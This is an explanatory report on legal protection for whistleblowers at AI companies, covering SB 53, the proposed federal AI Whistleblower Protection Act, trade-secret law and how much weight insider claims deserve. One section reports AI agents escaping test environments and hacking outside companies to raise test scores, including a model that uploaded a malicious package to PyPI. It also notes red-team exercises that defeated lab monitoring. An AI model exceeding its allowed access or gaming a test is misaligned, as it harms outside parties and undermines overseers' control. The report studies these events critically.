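Most whistleblower laws help people only after they have spoken. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that broad non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when courts would not enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. SEC rule 21F-17 addresses this problem by forbidding companies to impede anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, and an agreement can break the rule even if it never stopped anyone from doing so.

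The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's staff agreements relied on a federal rule that protects communication with the SEC. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 financial year, and one of them ended in an $18 million penalty. The rule doesn't cover other communication, so a company could comply with it and still forbid staff to talk to a safety researcher or a journalist.

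Alphabet's staff also have protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud. Anthropic's staff should have gained the same protection when its shares began trading in November 2026, and OpenAI's staff will not have it until their company lists. The law could protect an employee who reports a falsified safety test if the company had given investors the false result, but not one who reports a real danger that the company had fully disclosed to them.

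### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the US Senate with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that gaps in OpenAI's security could have let engineers steal its models, a report that would fit the second category.

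The bill takes its "substantial and specific" test from the 1989 law, under which courts have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A report that a particular model had given testers a working method for making a dangerous virus could meet the test. A belief that superintelligence will probably end badly concerns a harm that is serious enough but not specific, and the speaker might be unable to estimate when it would happen.

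The bill would protect people who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers and colleagues with the power to act. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Successful claimants would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. Employers could not use contracts to remove these rights or force disputes into arbitration.

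AIWI and its partners support the bill but want changes. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that employees would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

The phrase has a reasonable purpose, since every frontier model has some dangers that its developer is already managing, and reporting those would achieve little. The bill also requires only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, which makes the burden lighter than the critics suggest. But the critics are right that no federal whistleblower law uses the phrase, so the first employees to rely on it could not be sure how courts would interpret it.

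It is also unclear whether back pay would include equity, since the bill does not mention it and courts have not settled the question. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If half is equity and the engineer loses a year's pay, double back pay would be about $557,000 counting only salary, or $1.1 million counting equity as well.

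These critics campaign for stronger protection, and their two analyses are not independent, because Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, also helped write the commentary on SB 53. Still, they describe the main gaps in the legal texts accurately. For example, the bill omits breaches of state law, so it would not protect an employee who reported only a breach of SB 53 and could point to no wider danger.

Congress has not passed the bill. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chair of the responsible committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In late September, Grassley also tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The whistleblower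 bill was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The proposal could still pass, because half of its original sponsors are Democrats, but they will have to introduce it again.

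### Other bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, includes a whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues say it has, "to an extent", the same strengths as Grassley's bill, including the reasonable-belief standard, protection for both internal and external reports, and a ban on forced arbitration. They think it also shares that bill's weaknesses on silence agreements, unpaid testers and equity.

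Its sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would require developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) does not list protection for staff among these duties. Saxena also reports that, according to Trahan's office, the package would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

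If Congress did that without adding whistleblower protection, staff could lose some of what SB 53 gives them, because they could no longer report breaches of duties California could not enforce. Transformer reported in December that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, which would greatly reduce this risk.

Representatives Jan Schakowsky, Trahan and Tom Kean took a different approach in October with a bill that would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at a current or former workplace under the Federal Trade Commission's authority, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The commission polices deceptive business practices, so the bill might protect an employee who disclosed that a company was misleading customers about a product's safety.

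### Trade secrets

The main objection an AI company can make to such laws is that they put its trade secrets at risk. A report made under these laws could also help attackers get past a model's safeguards, as could the disclosures that the *Right to Warn* letter proposed allowing.

SB 53 addresses much of this by controlling how employees' reports are shared. It protects employees who report to officials, but not those who go to the public, and it exempts their reports from California's public records law. Officials who pass a report on must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The Attorney General's annual summary, due from 2027, must leave out trade secrets. Companies in other industries already give officials confidential documents, so the remaining risk is mainly that an official mishandles one.

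Federal trade-secret law also gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. Like ordinary whistleblower law, it does not clearly protect an evaluator who discloses a secret to warn of a danger that breaks no law. The trade-secret rules therefore favour the company most in the cases where the AI bills are trying to help employees.

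Companies can also object that employees will mistake ordinary technical disagreements for dangers and trigger official investigations. Requiring a reasonable belief and a specific danger filters out many such reports, though some mistaken ones will get through. An official can close a mistaken inquiry without much trouble, but a public accusation is harder to undo, which is a good reason for the law to protect private reports more generously than public ones.

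### How the rules apply to four people

Suppose an evaluator at a large lab in California discovers that a manager altered the results of a biological-weapons test before the company published a summary. The evaluator sends the evidence to the state Attorney General. Section 1102.5 protects the report, even if the evaluator is not a covered employee, because publishing a materially false statement about catastrophic risk breaches SB 53.

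If the lab dismisses the evaluator, they must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The lab must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the evaluator anyway. According to Gitau and colleagues, another California law presumes retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, unless the employer can show otherwise.

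An evaluator from an independent group such as METR who had the same evidence would be in a much weaker position, because California's law protects only employees. Grassley's bill would not clearly help either if the lab did not pay the group for its work. The dismissed OpenAI researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were employees, but METR is not on California's list of protected recipients. To make a protected report about the same matter, they would have had to go to an official or to someone inside OpenAI with authority to act.

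If the evaluator instead gave the altered results to a newspaper, the public might learn of the falsified test much sooner, but neither California law nor Grassley's bill protects disclosures to journalists. The lab could fire the evaluator for breaking a confidentiality agreement and sue, and federal trade-secret immunity would not apply. If the evaluator reported to the Attorney General first, that report would be protected, but a later conversation with a reporter would not.

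British and EU law might protect the evaluator. In Britain, a worker who goes to the press must normally believe that the information is substantially true and must not act for personal gain. The worker must usually have reported the matter already, or have good reason to fear punishment or the concealment of evidence, and going to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances. The EU directive protects public disclosure if earlier reports did not lead to appropriate action in time, if the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities are unlikely to deal with the matter effectively.

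Gitau and colleagues want similar conditions in the American bill, but accept that this would be unprecedented in the United States. Their proposal resembles the fourth principle of the *Right to Warn* letter, which left employees to judge for themselves when other routes had failed. Under a statute, though, a court could later decide whether that judgement was reasonable.

A researcher who posts a general warning on leaving, as Coxon did, is not making a protected disclosure under any of these laws, because the post describes no particular breach or danger and goes to the public. British tribunals, for instance, look for some factual content, not just a broad accusation. But the researcher has already left and revealed no secrets, and so may need little protection. The main legal threat would be a non-disparagement agreement, which is why OpenAI's old exit papers mattered so much.

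The law therefore makes it safest to keep public criticism vague and give details only in private. This may partly explain why resignation letters such as Mrinank Sharma's so often lack the evidence some readers want.

Finally, suppose that a year after leaving, a former employee writes to a Senate committee about a weakness that could let a foreign government steal the company's most advanced model. The company can no longer dismiss this person, but it could sue them, warn other employers against hiring them or leave them out of a share sale. Grassley's bill would cover the report and would forbid blacklisting and other discrimination after employment. A court would have to decide whether that includes exclusion from a share sale. The former employee's deadline for suing would run from the retaliation, so the year's delay before speaking would not matter.

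California's protection is less certain. SB 53 refers to employees without mentioning former ones, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts whether a "federal authority" includes members of Congress. New York, British and EU law also protect former employees, but each restricts who may receive the report. The former employee would have no whistleblower protection in California or New York for publishing the same facts in an essay. But whatever they signed on leaving, the company could not lawfully stop them from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC.

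## How much weight insider criticism deserves

The law mostly protects insiders when they share details in private, so the public often has to judge a former employee's claim on little evidence. Sincerity is a poor guide to accuracy, because a sincere person can be wrong, for example about a meeting they did not attend.

### Five tests for a claim

1. Could the person have seen it? Someone who took part in a conversation is a better witness than someone who heard about it later.
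2. Is it specific? A date, a document or a decision gives outsiders something to check and the company something to deny.
3. Is there a document or a second witness? Two people who heard a story from the same colleague count as one witness.
4. What did speaking cost or gain the person? A sacrifice suggests that they mean what they say, though it does not make them right.
5. Has later evidence borne the claim out? A company's own admission counts most, since it has every reason not to make one.

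The fifth test can override the others, because evidence may confirm a rumour or contradict a careful witness. The fourth is the weakest because it concerns the speaker's motives. All five apply to one claim at a time, so a person whose first claim passes still has to support the next.

| Claim | Could they have seen it? | Specific? | Document or second witness? | Cost or gain | Later evidence | Result |
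|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo: OpenAI threatened departing staff's vested equity to stop them criticising it | Yes, he was asked to sign | Yes | Hundreds of pages of leaked documents | Believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth | OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms | Confirmed |
| Alex Turner: Google managers assured him in March 2026 that it would refuse an "all lawful use" contract | Yes, by his account they told him | Yes | None published | Left without another job | Google signed such a contract in April, but nobody has confirmed the assurances | Plausible but unconfirmed |
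| Jacob Coxon: the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Yes, he worked with them | Partly | Three safety researchers broadly agreed | Lost his Anthropic shares, kept his OpenAI equity | Confirmed for the fear, less so for the date | Mostly confirmed |
| Ilya Sutskever: Y Combinator had pushed Sam Altman out for similar behaviour | No, he heard it at two removes | Yes | None | Wanted the board to dismiss Altman | Y Combinator's co-founder denied it | Weak |

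Sutskever's claim was as specific as Kokotajlo's, which made it easy for Paul Graham to contradict. The weight Turner's claim deserves could still rise or fall, because Google could publish what its managers told him, or a colleague who heard the same assurances could come forward.

Coxon's witnesses agree with him less closely than the headlines implied. Evan Hubinger said Coxon was correct but put the risk within the next decade, which runs to 2036 rather than 2030. Samuel Marks thought a catastrophe was possible within a few years. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, called the account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). All three were describing what people at the labs fear. Coxon's other charge, that neither company is acting responsibly, is a judgement about what the companies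 should do given that fear, and no witness can confirm it.

### Common objections to insider critics

The objection that warnings of doom advertise the product, by implying that it is very powerful, applies much more to executives than to former employees. Executives own large stakes and want to influence regulation, so it is fair to be careful with their warnings. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power and Turner's about military contracts make their former employers look bad without making the models look impressive.

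If the objection is right, we would also expect companies to exaggerate how fast AI is speeding up their research. According to METR, Anthropic's public report in August 2026 understated the speedup. In November, OpenAI published research that found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

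Critics also join or found rival companies. Leike went to Anthropic, Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, and some of the former staff who opposed OpenAI's restructuring worked at Anthropic. These ties are a good reason to discount their opinions of Altman's character, but not to discount a leaked contract. People who think their employer is careless would also tend to move to one they consider careful, so we would expect roughly the same move from sincere and self-interested critics. Coxon is harder to dismiss this way because he criticised both of his employers and left the industry.

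Critics who work for nonprofits can also have a personal stake in their warnings. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, best known for a scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong, so his reputation depends partly on the danger being real. METR employs two of the critics, Benton and the economist Tom Cunningham, and reports on its updates page about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026. People can now make a career of warning about AI, though it probably pays much less than owning shares in Anthropic.

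Another complaint, probably a correct one, is that those who leave are not typical of the staff. This matters for claims about what employees in general believe. The closest thing to a count of their views is the July letter on pacing AI development, which about one in ten of Anthropic's staff on LinkedIn had signed by the first evening. The rest may have disagreed, not seen it or preferred not to sign. Mother Jones adds that the AI safety community is small and its members are sometimes colleagues or even married to one another, so those who are alarmed may not have reached their conclusions independently. But whether other employees share a person's views has no bearing on whether a document that person reveals is genuine.

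The complaint that vague letters cannot be checked is mostly right. Mrinank Sharma's remark about "pressures to set aside what matters most" fails the second test, and nobody outside Anthropic can apply the third while his two internal documents stay confidential. His confidentiality agreement explains the vagueness, but the evidence is still missing. Such a letter is a reason to ask the company questions but a poor basis for conclusions about it.

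Forlini (2026), in the Fortune article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called Coxon's post "vague, with no proof, and no specific examples" and added that he offered no remedy. He named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no leader who should resign. She quoted Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, who said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he revealed nothing that was not already public.

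Forlini's point about evidence is stronger than her point about remedies. Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on restrictions on recursive self-improvement, and that international agreements could follow (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). Turner wrote Google a 25-page proposal, and the *Right to Warn* letter consisted mainly of requests. A person can also be right about a danger without knowing how to prevent it. Forlini saw some value in Coxon's post, because he had given up his shares and his lack of detail might make it easier for others to speak, but she thought a more specific post might already have led to action.

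### Models that broke into outside systems

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about companies' control of their AI systems than any resignation letter, because the companies reported them. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Gonzales dates the evaluations to the same month, so OpenAI told the public within three weeks.

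Anthropic reported its first three cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Claude models doing cybersecurity exercises had got into real organisations' systems because someone had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet. In a fourth case, one of its models had broken into a real system in January, but Anthropic found this only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The company was quick to report the cases it knew about, but it took about seven months to discover the one from January.

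In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later reran the scenario to see what would have stopped the model. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference. When the researchers told the model plainly that its actions were affecting real systems, it mostly stopped and never repeated the upload, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

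Anthropic also corrected its earlier statement that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. On 9 September it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims", because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had carried on despite the possibility of harm. It stressed that they had been running without the safeguards in its released products. Google was the last of the three to report such a case, which The Indian Express described that September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*.

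These incidents support insiders such as Coxon and Marks who say that developers cannot yet control their models reliably. They also fit William Saunders's warning to the Senate in 2024 that OpenAI might miss dangerous abilities in later systems. They weaken any general charge that the companies hide such failures, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic, though outsiders know only about the cases that a company has found and published.

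The public accounts of the incidents do not show whether haste was to blame. A badly configured test could come from commercial pressure or from an ordinary mistake. Outside testers whom both companies allowed in have also found weaknesses. METR's updates page lists a three-week attempt to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, published in March 2026, and a similar exercise at OpenAI that METR and Redwood Research staff carried out together, published in October. Each turned up several vulnerabilities that were new to the testers.

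### What METR found in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic has set itself a warning threshold, which Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its own AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI's effect on its research was significant but that the speed-up was below the threshold.

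*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the published report with a less confident unpublished version. In the unpublished version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two. It thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

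METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the warning line.

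The public statement was not a lie, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic's best guess was below the line. But readers told only that the company was under the line would not have known how close it was, or that Anthropic thought it might be over. This is the best independent support for Coxon's claim that AI companies use calmer words in public than in private, although he was talking about extinction risk, not the speed of research.

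It was also the second time in six months that METR had considered Anthropic's published case more reassuring than the evidence allowed. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

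Anthropic gave METR the material that exposed the gap. It shared internal data for 11 weeks, including test scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview its researchers. That counts against any suggestion that the company avoids scrutiny. But thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* pointed out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to order an outside review of the risk report.

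METR's larger study of Anthropic came out on the same day as the review. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR's overall estimate was about double the earlier pace, but it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for most of the change.

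Hubinger had said in September that recursive self-improvement was moving faster than Anthropic expected. That insider remark had no published data behind it, but it now had some outside support. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi was surprised that anyone was surprised, because people with inside information had been saying much the same for months.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks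 handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable defence, though withholding the causes also protects a commercial secret. METR measured only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may be slower.

METR is not completely independent of the company either. It takes no payment from AI developers, but they give it access and free use of their models. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires people in that position to withdraw. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had earlier reviewed a different part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything. When a company can veto a review,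 the criticism in it deserves more trust than the praise.

METR's finding covers only Anthropic. OpenAI used a similar measure in research from the same month and found a much smaller change at OpenAI. METR's work also cannot settle Shaya Zarkesh's charge that Anthropic makes the world less safe by speeding up the race, because METR measured how fast Anthropic is moving, not how much it pushes other companies to move faster.

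### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published its latest AI Safety Index, which graded nine companies on their safety practices. Gonzales reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ and OpenAI got a C. According to the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, Google DeepMind also got a C, and the Institute found that all three companies, along with Meta, had recently weakened or dropped the danger thresholds at which they had promised to stop development.

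No company earned an A in any category. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ for existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten all of humanity), and that the report called the industry's efforts there "entirely inadequate". The grades support the critics who say that no lab is ready for what it is trying to build. They also fit Coxon's opinion that Anthropic is "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies he worked for.

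The index complicates the contrast between Anthropic and Google on military work. Its panel singled out Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that linked Anthropic's technology to an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 girls. Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know how the military had used the system, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

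Nobody has established publicly what part, if any, Claude played in the strike. But in his answer, Amodei concedes the problem Turner raised about Google, that a company can keep its rules on paper and still be unable to see what a military customer does with its model. Anthropic, unlike Google, refused to drop two of its limits when the Pentagon demanded it. The index therefore supports the charge that Google went back on its weapons promises, but it leaves open how much better Anthropic's limits work in practice.

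The index is weaker evidence than METR's review because its seven graders rely on public material and what the companies choose to tell them, so a company can improve its grade by writing good documents. The Institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI and organised the 2018 pledge that Turner accuses Google's leaders of breaking. The grades use evidence only up to 3 June, so they do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's incidents or anything the companies did in response.

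### What speaking out changed

A change counts as a documented effect of a disclosure if the people who made the change cited the disclosure, or if they soon changed the very thing it exposed and had no other evident reason to do so. Otherwise, the change is only known to have come after the disclosure. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's record of six named insiders includes both kinds of change, so each link needs to be checked separately.

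| Insider | Employer | What AIWI credits to the case | How firm the link is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Exposure of the exit terms; influence on California's SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill | Firm for the exit terms, unproven for the laws |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Influence on the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act | Partial, because both were already in draft when she went public in 2021 |
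| Jack Poulson | Google | Help in ending a censored search engine for China | Partial, because the press had already exposed the project |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Help in bringing about a recall of 2 million vehicles | Uncertain, because regulators were investigating Tesla's driving software by 2021 |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Safety updates to an image generator | Fairly firm, because the updates concerned the fault he reported |
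| Timnit Gebru | Google | A congressional inquiry; changes to Google's work on AI ethics | Firm for the inquiry, less so for the changes |

AIWI says in its introduction that Kokotajlo's case influenced SB 53 and the proposed federal law, but later says the direct link to policy is unknown. The second statement is safer. Both measures address problems that he helped to expose, and their drafters may well have had him in mind, but Saunders's testimony and a complaint to the securities regulator came in the same year and may also have influenced them. His effect on OpenAI's exit papers is much clearer, since the company dropped the clause within a week of Vox's first article and Altman apologised publicly.

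AIWI reports that all six people tried internal channels before going outside the company, and that every case led to some change there. The second finding partly reflects how AIWI selected its cases, because a disclosure that achieved nothing is less likely to attract attention. AIWI also did not consult the companies, which might have given other reasons for the changes.

In 2026, the effects of Coxon's post are the hardest to judge. It passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's, by Lichtenberg's count. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Both were responding to the post, but with statements rather than laws. Senator Bernie Sanders was also working on a bill to pause AI development.

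Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's timing was good because the public had turned against AI data centres earlier that year, with 64 per cent in one survey opposed to building them rapidly. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described how repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible. This can happen with true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

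Anthropic's correction about its hacking incidents came a day after Coxon's post, and Amodei's call for a slowdown also followed the post that week, but there is no evidence that the post caused either. The correction rested on new experiments that probably took much longer than a day. The case that criticism had an effect is stronger for Anthropic's 2024 change to its severance terms, which began two weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit papers, although the company gave its mission as the reason.

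The results for the insiders themselves were also uneven. Three of AIWI's six insiders went on to found organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the employer they criticised. Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and says he then faced surveillance and sanctions. He won both legal cases he brought and received about £10,000 in compensation, but according to AIWI he still cannot find work.
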